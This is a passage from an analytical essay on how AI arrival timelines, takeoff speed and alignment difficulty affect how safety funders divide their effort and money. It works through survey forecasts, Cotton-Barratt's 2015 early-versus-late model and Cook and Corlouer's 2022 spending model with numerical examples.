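| Before 2025 | 65% | 85% | 50% |
| 2025–2029 | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 55% | 63% | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 50% | 46% | 16% |
| 2060 or later | 45% | 34% | 15% |

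Of the 31, 29 thought the risk was lower if AGI arrived in 2040–2059 than if it arrived in 2025–2029. One gave the same figure for both periods, and one thought the later period was more dangerous. The median difference between a person's two answers was 28 percentage points. Answers varied much more between people, from 3% to 99% for 2025–2029. The correlation across people between the answers for the two periods was about +0.77, so people who were pessimistic about one period were usually pessimistic about the other. The 28-point difference is the relevant figure for a planner's beliefs because it measures how one person's risk estimate changes with the arrival date, whereas the correlation describes how forecasters compare with one another.

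Lifland also gave his probability for each period, so we can calculate a correlation across possible worlds. He put 37% on AGI before 2040. His forecasts imply a 56% chance of catastrophe if that happens and 47% if it doesn't, a correlation of only +0.09. The median survey responses imply a stronger link, with a 75% chance of catastrophe if AGI comes early and 46% if it comes late. For a planner who gives short timelines a 40% chance, those medians produce a correlation of +0.29. Both correlations are well below the +0.5 used in the earlier budget calculations.

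These forecasts have several weaknesses. The poll's respondents were volunteers from forums where concern about AI is common, and the poll didn't define AGI. Metaculus doesn't say how many forecasters are behind its figures or label them as a community forecast, so they deserve less weight than the poll. Forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) asked a narrower question on the same site, and 142 forecasters put the chance of extinction at 2%. Extinction within five years is only one kind of existential catastrophe, and the forecasters may have been different people, but the gap is larger than any effect of the arrival date.

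### Why these forecasts don't measure intrinsic difficulty

The poll and the Metaculus question are both about catastrophe, which depends on the time available as well as on how much work alignment takes. Suppose alignment has a 40% chance of being intrinsically hard, regardless of when AGI arrives. If it is hard, the chance of catastrophe is 90% with short timelines and 60% with long ones. If it is easy, those chances are 30% and 10%. The overall risk is then 54% with short timelines and 30% with long ones, even though difficulty and timelines are independent.

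Catastrophe can be more likely with short timelines even if early AI is easier to align. In the worked example of Byrnes's argument, the chance of hard alignment was 35% with short timelines and 55% with long ones. With the same chances of catastrophe as above, the overall risk is 51% if timelines are short and 38% if they are long. A respondent could therefore agree with Byrnes and still give lower answers for later periods, as nearly everyone in the poll did.

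Lifland's explanation of his own forecast suggests that he was thinking mainly about time. He divided his 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe into three parts:

- a 10% chance that alignment isn't very hard and ordinary precautions are enough;
- a 20% chance that researchers solve it mostly through hard technical work, with help from weaker AI systems;
- a 20% chance that they need hard technical work and also a slowdown achieved through governance and coordination.

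He thought timelines mattered little for the first part. Longer timelines would probably help with the second by allowing more time for technical work and for the field to grow, though they might also leave less time to study powerful systems. He was unsure about the third, because a later race might have leaders who didn't care about alignment at all. None of this implies that early AI is intrinsically harder to align.

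Another poll participant described a different difficulty with conditional forecasts. This person expected AGI soon and had often said that things would probably be fine if forecasters with longer timelines, such as Christiano, were right. Yet their forecast of the risk from late AGI came out higher than they expected. To someone with short timelines, late AGI could mean that Christiano was right, but it could also mean that a frightening accident in 2025 led to a ban on AI, which held for 15 years until North Korea built it anyway. By then there would be a large compute overhang and a faster takeoff. A planner needs to know what forecasters would believe if AGI arrived late, which is different from what they would believe if they shared a colleague's timelines.

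There is even less evidence about takeoff. Metaculus has listed a forecast of 28.7 months from weak AGI to the first superintelligence, but this single figure covers all AGI arrival dates. Neither it nor the risk forecasts show whether forecasters expect a faster takeoff if AGI comes early.

A method from the Forecasting Research Institute could help. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build simplified networks of forecasting questions, in which the answer to one question changes the forecast for another, and tested the method on the debate over AI risk. A planner could apply it to timelines, takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. If each variable has two possible values, she needs seven probabilities from a forecaster: the chance of short timelines, the chances of fast takeoff with short and with long timelines, and the chances of hard alignment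 in each of the four combinations of timelines and takeoff speed.

The question about hard alignment would also need to be worded so that the answer doesn't depend on the deadline. For example, it could ask whether 1,000 researchers with 20 years and access to the relevant kind of AI could align it. The poll, the Metaculus question and the survey answers that Heninger checked include nothing like this, so they provide no estimate of P(hard | short) or P(hard | long) in the intrinsic sense.

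## Cotton-Barratt's 2015 model of early and late AI

In a 2015 report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt argued that a planner can have good reason to favour work on early AI even if she has no idea whether it would be harder to align. He asked how people working on AI safety should divide their effort between the possibility that roughly human-level AI would arrive within 20 years and the possibility that it would take 20 to 70 years. He left out later dates because work done in 2015 would probably matter less if AI arrived then.

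In 2015, Cotton-Barratt thought the field might be neglecting the possibility that AI would come early. Almost everyone then thought AI was much more likely to come late, which seemed a good reason to concentrate on that case.

### Ord's argument for building up first

The report was partly a reply to Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, from a year earlier. Ord advised people to spend the next decade mainly on building up their ability to do safety work, and to leave most research on specific risks until later.

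Ord's main reason was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone who spends ten years trying to make AI safer may find that she chose the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

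Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money and political influence, since people can use them for whatever turns out to matter. Ord thought an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. He also favoured early work on choosing the right direction and on improving skills and organisations, because the benefits last. He was less sure about research that has to happen in sequence. It needs an early start, but the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

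Ord took his timescale from a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The median among leading AI researchers was 2050. Those dates left 25 to 35 years to prepare, and the large return on recruiting depends on having that much time. If the effort that recruits contribute grows by 20% a year, one hour becomes about 95 hours after 25 years, but only about six after ten.

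Cotton-Barratt replied that nobody knew when AI would arrive, and that if it came early, only the people already in the field could do much. He therefore saw more reason than Ord did to start direct research immediately, even if that meant guessing what the AI would look like and solving only some cases.

### Why an extra year of work is worth less when others do more

The argument relies on logarithmic returns, as the budget calculations do. Cotton-Barratt derived this rule in an earlier essay on problems of unknown difficulty. He assumed that a problem is solved once total work passes some threshold, and that people don't know the threshold even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test of that uncertainty, no tenfold range should contain more than 30% of the probability.

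The simplest assumption is that the threshold is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between a lowest plausible value x and a highest plausible value y. The chance that z units of work are enough is then

ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x),

and one more unit raises that chance by about

1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ x)).

Suppose alignment takes between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. Doubling the total work from 300 to 600 researcher-years raises the chance of success by 7.5 percentage points, and so does doubling it from 3,000 to 6,000. But the gain from one extra researcher-year is inversely proportional to the total work, so it falls from 0.036 points when the total is 300 to 0.0036 when it is 3,000.

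The same formula shows why people can easily overestimate their own effect. *beware point estimates of problem difficulty* discusses the argument that the world is just short of solving some problem, so a final push would solve it. If alignment certainly took 600 researcher-years and others were going to supply 590, ten more would guarantee success. If the difficulty is instead uncertain over the wide range above, those ten researcher-years raise the chance of success by only 0.18 percentage points.

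Logarithmic returns also make it less important to know how tractable a problem is. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the highest plausible difficulty enters the formula only through its logarithm, so even a large error in estimating it rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of ten. The amount of other work enters directly and can easily change the answer by more.

The rule doesn't hold if people know something definite about the difficulty. For example, if part of the problem is routine work that takes 1,000 researcher-years, no smaller amount can solve it. If a slow but reliable method takes 100,000 researcher-years, the chance of success jumps when the total work reaches that level.

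### The direct model

Cotton-Barratt's first model compares one extra unit of work on early AI with one extra unit on late AI. Its value is the probability of facing that problem, times the relevance of work done now, divided by all the work the problem will ever receive before it needs a solution. The comparison is therefore a product of three ratios:

early value ÷ late value = (p_early ÷ p_late) × (n_early ÷ n_late) × (r_late ÷ r_early).

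Here p is the probability, n is the relevance of present work and r is the total work. He asked researchers at the institute for estimates of each ratio, and of a fourth that he needed for his second model:

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early ÷ late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, late ÷ early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
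| Work done so far, late ÷ early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

The first median means that, if AI arrived within 70 years, it had about an 18% chance of arriving in the first 20. Multiplying the first three medians gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3,

so an extra unit of work was about three times as valuable if it addressed early AI, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

All of that advantage comes from neglectedness and foresight, because the model assumes early and late AI are equally dangerous and have the same spread of possible difficulty. Late AI would receive ten times as much work in total, and people in 2015 had a somewhat better idea of what would help with early AI.

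Making early alignment harder wouldn't necessarily change the result. Suppose early AI takes between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years to align, ten times the range used above. With 300 researcher-years of work, the chance of success falls from 37% to 12%, but one more researcher-year still adds 0.036 percentage points. If the range starts at 1,000, the extra year adds nothing, because 301 researcher-years would still be too few. So a correlation between short timelines and hard alignment matters in this model only if it shifts the range so far that the available work falls outside it, or changes the range's width. Cook and Corlouer's 2022 spending model treats cases where early AI is harder to align differently.

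The advantage of early work also shrinks as more people do it. At the median estimates, the two kinds of work are equally valuable when the ratio of total work on early AI to total work on late AI is 0.22 × 1.5 = 0.33. The researchers expected a ratio of 0.1. The model therefore supports roughly tripling the work on early AI, but not favouring it beyond that point.

### A model in which work attracts more work

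The direct model assumes that present work has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so his second model assumes instead that the work on each problem grows exponentially, and that increasing the total so far by 1% also makes every later total 1% larger.

With logarithmic returns, the deadline then stops mattering. Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years of work on a problem, and one more person adds a year. If the total would have reached 300 by an early deadline, it reaches 303. If it would have reached 3,000 by a late one, it reaches 3,030. Either way, the chance of success rises by about 0.11 points. The value of an extra unit now depends on the work done so far, not on the total at the deadline, and foresight drops out of the simplified formula. The median estimates give

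0.22 × 3 = 0.66,

which makes work on late AI about one and a half times as valuable. Early AI still gains from neglectedness, because it had received a third as much past work, but not by enough to make up for its lower probability.

Cotton-Barratt thought the second model was probably too favourable to late AI, because fields don't grow exponentially forever and some growth comes from outside events rather than earlier work. He expected the truth to lie between the two results. He also concluded that work on late AI is useful mainly when it attracts more people, so anyone doing it should plan to attract them.

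The true figure could also lie outside that range. In his follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt noted that other funders may eventually put less into a problem if someone else has already taken the best opportunities. They have more time to do so if AI arrives late. If each unit of present work on late AI displaced half a unit of later work, and present work on early AI displaced none, the direct model's figure would double from 3.3 to 6.6.

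### How much weight the estimates can bear

Only eight people estimated the first ratio, and five estimated each of the others. All of them worked at one institute. The eight discussed the first ratio before giving their answers, so those answers may not be independent.

Their estimates differ enough to reverse the conclusion. In the direct model, combining the lowest estimates of every ratio makes early work about an eighth as valuable as late work, and combining the highest makes it 153 times as valuable. Perhaps nobody held either extreme combination, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that replacing one person's estimates with another's could change the answer from definitely favouring early work to definitely favouring late work. He thought better estimates would be valuable, since hardly anyone had tried to make them.

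The estimates of foresight for early and late AI are surprisingly close. Ord thought that working decades too soon might waste nine tenths of a project's value, but the researchers' median estimate was that present work was only 1.5 times as relevant to early AI as to late AI. One person even thought it was half as relevant. Ord's view and the median could both be right if people in 2015 were also poor at predicting what would help with AI 15 years away.

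In the appendix, Cotton-Barratt gives fuller versions of both models, which include two ratios he had left out because he expected them to be close to 1. The first compares the ranges of possible difficulty for early and late alignment. If the range covered six orders of magnitude for early alignment and only three for late alignment, an extra unit of early work would be worth half as much as in the simple model, reducing 3.3 to about 1.7. The second ratio appears only in the growth model and compares how fast work on the two problems grows. If work on late AI grew twice as fast, 0.66 would fall to 0.33. Neither ratio is likely to be large, but together they could outweigh a modest advantage.

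The model also requires the average of 1/r, which is different from 1 divided by the average of r. Suppose early AI will receive 300 researcher-years, and late AI is equally likely to receive 1,000 or 10,000. Late AI's average total is 5,500, about 18 times as much. But an extra researcher-year is worth more if the total is 1,000, so the correct ratio is only about 6. Comparing expected totals would therefore overstate how crowded late AI is.

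Cotton-Barratt says the assumption of logarithmic returns does much of the work. He believes it fits most research fields, because researchers solve the cheapest problems first. In an essay on this pattern, Cotton-Barratt cites American drug approvals, which grew roughly linearly while the resources going into research grew exponentially. But he also cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler suggesting that new fields follow a square-root rule instead, at least if the number of first-rate contributors is a fair measure of progress. AI safety was certainly a new field in 2015. With square-root returns, a tenfold difference in total work changes the value of an extra unit by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and the direct model gives

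0.22 × 1.5 × 3.2 ≈ 1.

Early and late work would then have been about equally valuable.

Because the model was so uncertain, Cotton-Barratt also asked whether people would naturally do too much or too little for early AI. They might do too much because they prefer problems that feel close and concrete. They might do too little because anyone who prepares for an unlikely early arrival will probably look foolish afterwards, and few people want to spend 20 years on work that will later seem pointless. He thought the fear of looking foolish was probably stronger. His model is therefore weak evidence for moving money towards early AI, but better evidence that a low probability alone was no reason to ignore it.

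### The same model in 2026

The odds of early AI have risen a lot since 2015. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked AI researchers when there will be a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), their answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. AI Impacts did not publish the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, until September 2026.

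If the 2042 date is right, AI is more likely than not to arrive within 20 years of 2026, so the ratio of early to late probability is at least 1, compared with 0.22 in the original estimates. That date is far from certain, because only about 10% of the researchers invited to the survey replied, and they gave a date of 2098 for the automation of every occupation. But the forecasters in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median date of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task, which would put the ratio well above 1.

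The field has grown too, from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. This lowers the value of one more person in both cases, but which case is more neglected depends on future growth. Suppose the field has done 4,000 researcher-years of work so far, and AI arrives in either ten or forty years. If the staff stays at 1,100, the totals by then are 15,000 and 48,000 researcher-years, a ratio of about 3. If it grows by 10% a year, the ratio is about 23. The original median of 10 is still possible, but it assumes the field will keep growing for decades.

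Much current work also concerns language models, the kind of AI most likely to arrive soon. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt had to argue for more attention to early AI. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* argues nearly the opposite, that people should also work on what would help if AGI came in 20 or 50 years.

The next table applies both models to the new situation. The values for 2026 are illustrative, and "early" now means before 2046.

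| | 2015 medians | New odds only | New odds and field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early ÷ late | 0.22 | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance of present work, early ÷ late | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, late ÷ early | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Work done so far, late ÷ early | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Direct model, early ÷ late value** | **3.3** | **15** | **4.5** |
| **Growth model, early ÷ late value** | **0.66** | **3** | **0.5** |

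If the odds of early AI were all that had changed since 2015, early work would come out clearly ahead in both models. But if early AI is also less neglected now, the two models give conflicting results again, much as they did in 2015. Using the values in the last column, a planner who gives early AI an 80% chance would get 18 from the direct model and 2 from the growth model, so she should favour early work whichever model she trusts. At even odds, her choice depends on how much she expects her work to attract other people.

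Help from AI could further weaken the neglectedness argument. Cotton-Barratt's totals count all relevant work, no matter who does it. If AI systems contributed the equivalent of 50,000 researcher-years shortly before either deadline, the totals would rise from 15,000 and 48,000 to 65,000 and 98,000. Late AI would then receive only 1.5 times as much work as early AI, and at even odds the direct model would favour early work by a factor of about 2.3. A fast takeoff might leave no time for that help, which would restore most of the original ratio.

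The 20-year boundary is also less useful than it was, because it puts AI in 2028 and AI in 2044 in the same category. Cotton-Barratt called it somewhat arbitrary and invited readers to move it. A programme that recruits students and trains them for three years can't help with AI that arrives in 2028, however fast the field is growing, so the direct model is the better guide for that date. By 2044 those students could have trained several generations of students themselves, and the growth model would matter much more.

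## Cook and Corlouer's 2022 spending model

With Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic returns, making early alignment harder often changes nothing, because another year of work still adds the same amount to the chance of success. That can't be true of a problem people will almost certainly solve or have almost no hope of solving. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) used an S-shaped success curve instead. They worked out how quickly a funder should spend her money to give AGI the best chance of going well, for three levels of difficulty and three arrival dates.

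### One funder, two stocks and a curve

The model has a single funder who controls all the money available for reducing AI risk, about $4 billion in 2022. Each year she can save it or spend it on research or influence. Research covers technical knowledge, trained researchers and safe AI models that she controls. Influence is her say over how other people develop AGI, through personal contacts or laws.

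With Cook and Corlouer's best guesses filled in, and spending in millions of dollars a year, the equations are roughly:

change in money = interest − research spending − influence spending

change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

change in influence = c × (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 − 25% of existing influence

Here c is how much influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. It was 0.6 in 2022 and eventually falls to 0.02, as more groups compete to influence a growing number of AI developers. The small exponents make returns diminish steeply, so doubling research spending produces only 23% more research that year. By 2050, about 43% of the research from 2022 would still be useful, but less than 0.1% of the influence would remain.

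Research (R) and influence (I) combine into a single number, preparedness (S):

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The weight γ sets how much research matters compared with influence, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance of success is

Q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))),

where S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance and l is the steepness of the curve. The funder picks the spending path that maximises utility, which is the sum over all years of

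chance that AGI arrives that year × Q × e^(−dt).

The last factor is a discount, where t is the number of years from now and d is 2% a year. It mainly accounts for the risk of other catastrophes that would make the work pointless, and it makes a success in 2100 count about a fifth as much as one in 2022. A commenter on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought 2% was far too high for that purpose.

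The other inputs, about 40 of them, are just as open to challenge. Cook, who chose the values, wrote that he had thought about each for "at least five minutes", sometimes no more. He derived the $4 billion from the total wealth of donors in the effective altruism movement, which funds much of the work on AI safety. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed a few weeks after the essay came out. Halving the $4 billion lowers utility from 0.32 to 0.22.

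### How difficulty changes the best rate of spending

Cook and Corlouer defined difficulty by the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, which they set at 25% for easy alignment, 10% for medium and 4% for hard. They also made the curve flatter for harder problems, with a steepness of 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The table gives the average share of her money that the funder should spend each year until 2030.

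| Alignment is | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Harder alignment calls for faster spending if AGI will probably come by 2030, and for slower spending if it will probably come later.

Cook and Corlouer give inconsistent figures for hard alignment with later dates. The table follows the paragraph that covers all nine cases, but they also give 6% for 2040 and both 6.5% and 9% for 2050. The 6% and the 9% appear in the same sentence, and swapping them would remove most of the disagreement. Whichever figures are right, the funder spends less than she would if alignment were easy.

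It probably comes from the shape of the curve. On the left side of an S-curve, each unit of preparedness adds more than the one before, so a funder facing a hard problem does best to build up a lot of preparedness for the years when AGI is most likely. If those years are far off, she can save first. Cook and Corlouer assume that her money grows by 20% a year at the start, slowing to 8.5%, so a dollar saved in 2022 becomes about four by 2032. If AGI is likely by 2030, she doesn't have time to save first. When alignment is easy, she is already near the steep part of the curve, and spending helps straight away, whenever AGI is likely to arrive.

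The 35% says how fast to spend if AGI is coming soon and alignment is hard. It doesn't mean that this combination should get 35% of a budget, or that money achieves much there. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best path raises utility by 12% if the median date is 2030 and alignment is hard, but by 38% if alignment is easy. The starting chance of success is also lower in the hard case, so the difference in percentage points must be larger still. With a 2050 median and hard alignment, the best path gains less than 2%. (The essay's text puts the gain for medium difficulty and a 2040 median at around 30%, but its table has 14.9%.)

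Other ways of modelling the decision give much lower rates. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a different model, in which the best rate is at most 5% a year even if AGI is likely to come soon. Cook also got lower rates when he later drew nearly all the inputs at random many times and looked for a policy that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4 to 6% a year, and the best two-stage policy was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He warned that he had used few samples, and that the rates would probably have been higher if he hadn't allowed for last-minute spending.

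Nothing in Cook's account of these random draws suggests that he linked difficulty to timelines. The nine cases don't link them either, since each fixes both. Yet a link should matter, because harder alignment raises the best spending rate if AI comes early and lowers it if AI comes late. A rough check can use the four corner cells, which combine easy or hard alignment with a median AI arrival date of 2030 or 2040. If short timelines and hard alignment each have a 40% chance, the weighted average of the four rates is 20% if the two are independent, 22% if their correlation is +0.5, and 18% if it is −0.5. The direction of the effect is probably right, although the best single policy differs from the average of the best policies for each case, as Cook's lower figures show.

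### Warning time before AGI

The model does not include takeoff speed. The closest thing is a "fire alarm", a period that starts when the funder learns exactly when AGI will arrive and can spend some of her savings on last-minute work. Cook and Corlouer suggest estimating its length by imagining that a leading company has built AGI but is holding it back as unsafe, and asking how far behind a less careful company would be. They guessed six months, with a 90% range from one month to two years.

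If the funder can spend 10% of her money during a six-month alarm, utility is 36% higher than with no alarm. If she can spend 20% during a year-long alarm, it is 56% higher. A takeoff fast enough to remove the year of warning would therefore reduce utility by 36%, and one that cut the warning to six months would reduce it by 13%. Because the year-long alarm also allows twice as much spending, we can't tell from these results how much of the difference comes from the extra time and how much from the extra money.

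Surprisingly, an alarm also makes it worth spending more beforehand, rather than saving for it. This may be because Cook expected money to achieve very little in a crisis. In the model, doubling research spending during the alarm produces only 3.5% more research, because few people would have the access and skill to help. Doubling the research that already exists makes the same period 23% more productive. If these figures are right, earlier safety work is more valuable when takeoff is slow enough for people to build on it.

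The model's alarm leaves out most of what people hope to gain from a slow takeoff. Cook and Corlouer don't include AI systems that speed up safety research, though they suggest that someone who expects such help could set the model's returns to research higher during the alarm.

### Where extra work achieves most

The success curve can show whether the worst combination, short timelines and hard alignment, deserves the most effort. The next table shows how much one more unit of preparedness adds to the chance of success, calculated from Cook and Corlouer's three curves at the 2022 level of preparedness and at a later, higher level.

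| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra units needed for a 50% chance of success | 5.5 | 22 | 64 |
| Gain from one more unit at the 2022 level (percentage points) | 3.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Gain after 20 extra units | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Gain after 60 extra units | almost 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

When preparedness is low, extra work helps most if alignment is easy. As preparedness grows, extra work helps most if alignment is of medium difficulty, and later if it is hard. Extra work helps more in the hard case than in the easy case only after about 23 extra units, when the chance of success is 97% if alignment is easy and 12% if it is hard.

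Short timelines leave less time to build preparedness, so they tend to put hard alignment on the flat part of its curve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the world gains 20 units of preparedness before AGI if timelines are short and 60 if they are long, and that a unit costs the same either way. Extra work then adds 0.5 points per unit in the short-and-hard case and 1.2 in the long-and-hard case. A correlation of +0.5 between short timelines and hard alignment makes the short-and-hard case more than twice as likely as the long-and-hard one. Even then, the long-and-hard case is slightly better value after weighting each gain by its probability.

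The same test can be applied to Cotton-Barratt's result that an extra unit of work in 2015 was 3.3 times as valuable if it addressed early AI. Suppose the logarithm of the work that alignment takes follows a bell curve. People succeed if they do at least that much work, so the value of a little more is proportional to the height of the bell curve at the amount they have. Let that amount be k standard deviations above the median difficulty. If early alignment turns out to be one standard deviation harder than expected, the value of extra early work is multiplied by

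e^(k − ½).

| Chance of success before the change | Chance after it | Multiplier | The ratio of 3.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 84% | 4.5 | 15 |
| 84% | 50% | 1.65 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 16% | 0.61 | 2.0 |
| 16% | 2% | 0.22 | 0.7 |

Making early alignment harder weakens the case for early work if resources would otherwise have matched the median difficulty (third row), though early work is still favored. It strengthens the case if resources would otherwise have been one standard deviation above the median (second row). The multiplier is exactly 1 when the chance of success falls from 69% to 31%.

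So if early AI is harder to align, only someone who would otherwise have been fairly optimistic about success should put more effort into it for that reason. Someone who already thought success unlikely should put in less.

A bell curve would also change the starting figure of 3.3, because early AI receives only a tenth as much work and so sits further left on the curve. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, and the work on late AI would be just enough to solve a problem of median difficulty, this alone reduces 3.3 to 2.0.

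Small amounts of money can be useful even when the curve is S-shaped. In Cook and Corlouer's results for different starting budgets, utility is 0.09 with $400 million, 0.22 with $2 billion, 0.32 with $4 billion and 0.67 with $40 billion. Each extra billion adds about 0.08 over the first step, 0.05 over the second and 0.01 over the third. The curve is S-shaped in preparedness, but extra money still has diminishing returns because the amount of preparedness each dollar buys falls steeply. If that holds for other cases too, a planner has less reason to leave any scenario completely unfunded.

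### Worlds that look almost hopeless

Cook and Corlouer ask users of their model to separate three kinds of world: those where AGI goes well whatever people do, those where people can affect the outcome, and those where it goes badly whatever they do. Users should enter figures only for the second kind, because the other two don't change the best spending path. A planner who thinks short timelines with hard alignment would leave almost no chance of success would put most of those worlds in the third group.

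Worlds that are beyond help matter to a planner dividing money between scenarios. Suppose that four out of five worlds with short timelines and hard alignment are beyond help, while every other scenario can still be influenced. If leverage would otherwise be equal across scenarios, it is one fifth as high in the short-and-hard scenario, which pushes that scenario's share of the budget well below its probability.

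Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute MIRI and one of the field's best-known pessimists, thinks nearly all worlds look like this. In a 2021 discussion at MIRI, he said he saw no way to succeed through hard work alone, mainly because he thought the technical problem was too hard. Even if one careful group built AGI first, he expected others to build it between three months and two years later, and he didn't think anyone could use that time to align a system powerful enough to stop them.

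In a mostly serious essay published on April Fools' Day 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky placed humanity so far down the logistic success curve that doubling its chances would take them "from 0% to 0%". He proposed measuring progress in log odds instead. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and on a logistic curve each unit of preparedness multiplies the odds by the same factor. Two people can then agree that a discovery doubles the odds, even if one starts from a 1% chance of success and the other from 80%.

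Log odds work well for comparing projects within one scenario, since whatever raises the odds most also raises the probability most. They can mislead a planner who is choosing between scenarios. Doubling the odds adds about 17 percentage points if the probability of success starts at 50%, but only 0.0001 points if it starts at one in a million. A planner who averaged log odds across scenarios would treat the two doublings as equally valuable and give far too much to the nearly hopeless scenario. She should first work out the overall probability of success across scenarios.

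That calculation gives most weight to worlds in which the pessimist is wrong. Suppose a planner puts 90% on a theory that the chance of success is 0.1% and 10% on a theory that it is 50%. With a steepness of 0.10, one more unit of preparedness adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of success under the first theory and 2.5 under the second. After weighting by probability, about 97% of the value of her work comes from the second theory, which she thinks is probably false.

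Yudkowsky warned against taking this too far. People facing terrible odds tend to assume something convenient, such as a cooperative government, and make plans that work only if it is true. Each assumption may seem reasonable, but if three independent ones each have a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is less than 1%. A commenter on *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky by the safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish, recalled him saying that people can get away with making such an assumption about once. In the MIRI discussion, Yudkowsky advised preparing for an unknown "miracle", some way his model is too gloomy, by doing better in the world he expects, because that leaves people better placed whatever form the miracle takes.

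Ladish agreed about the danger but wanted a more hopeful way to think about it. Card players who are losing "play to their outs" by working out which unlikely cards could still win the game and planning for those. He distinguished "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to go right in any successful plan. Someone can sensibly work on one necessary part even if the other parts will probably fail. Several commenters objected that AI researchers, unlike card players, don't know their outs. Someone who wrongly believes she has found the only way to win may recklessly ruin better options she never noticed.

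The case against near-hopelessness is that nobody knows enough to be sure of it. We don't know how accurately training will reward the behaviour people want, or whether capable systems will form ambitious goals of their own. Training on human text may help, and basic checks may be enough to make deception harder than obedience. If AI of roughly human level proved cheap to align, safe systems could soon outnumber unsafe ones and help with alignment research, monitoring and computer security. Success might then need only ordinary competence and some luck. On this view, the world is nearer the middle of the curve, where any extra work helps.

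The two sides disagree most about the period after the first human-level systems. Yudkowsky expects the technology to spread until someone careless uses it. The optimistic view depends on aligned systems keeping their advantage, and on a takeoff slow enough for them to do useful work before much stronger systems appear. Short timelines and hard alignment together may therefore be close to hopeless only if takeoff is fast.

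### Betting on long timelines

If early AI looks hopeless, a funder might save her money for the possibility that AI comes late, even though she thinks it will probably come early. Cook and Corlouer found that this is only occasionally the best plan. It requires:

- a very low chance of success now, but a steep rise once preparedness reaches a level that is achievable within a few decades;
- a low discount rate;
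- influence that either stays affordable or matters little.

In their example, the median date is 2030, the discount rate is low, and research can replace most influence. The chance of success would have been 0.1% if AGI had come in 2022, and the steepness is 0.10. Raising the chance to 50% would take about 69 extra units of preparedness, only slightly more than the 64 needed in their ordinary hard case, where the best plan is to spend quickly. But the chance rises later in the example, and after 30 extra units it is only 2%, compared with 16% in the ordinary hard case. A planner therefore needs to know both how far she is from solving the problem and whether partial progress would help.

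Many safety measures probably help even when they are incomplete. Better monitoring, for example, can catch some dangerous behaviour. A theory that can't be used until it is finished is closer to Cook and Corlouer's example, so it may better suit a bet on long timelines.

A funder who saves for late AI, or spends everything on early AI, may be wrong about the date. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares timelines with medians of 2027 and 2039. It finds that correcting a mistake is worth most when alignment is hard and the funder was wrongly confident that AGI would come early, because she has already spent money that could have taken her to the steep part of the curve later. But its summary gives a larger gain for correcting the opposite mistake. A funder who wrongly expected the later date gains 40%, while one who wrongly expected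 the earlier date gains 20%. The evidence for saving is therefore weak outside the hard case. Small changes in belief, such as moving from 40% to 60% confidence in the early date, make it worth very little to change the plan.

The opposite bet can also make sense. A funder who expects AGI around 2050 may still do best by spending heavily now if research is a poor substitute for influence, and influence either fades quickly or will soon become expensive. Influence bought today would be worth almost nothing by 2050, so this spending would help mainly if AGI comes early. Cook and Corlouer thought this bet deserved more study because the chance to make it won't last.

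Both bets depend on what other people do, which the model mostly leaves out. Cook and Corlouer considered this its biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. If universities and companies will do most of the research needed for AI that arrives late anyway, money saved for that research is worth less than the model implies. Money for long timelines is then better spent on work that others won't do later, or that needs an early start. One of Forethought's examples is building up AI safety research in China, which would take years. Chinese attitudes to safety are also more likely to matter if AGI comes late.

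## Forethought's 2026 comparison of 2027, 2035 and 2045

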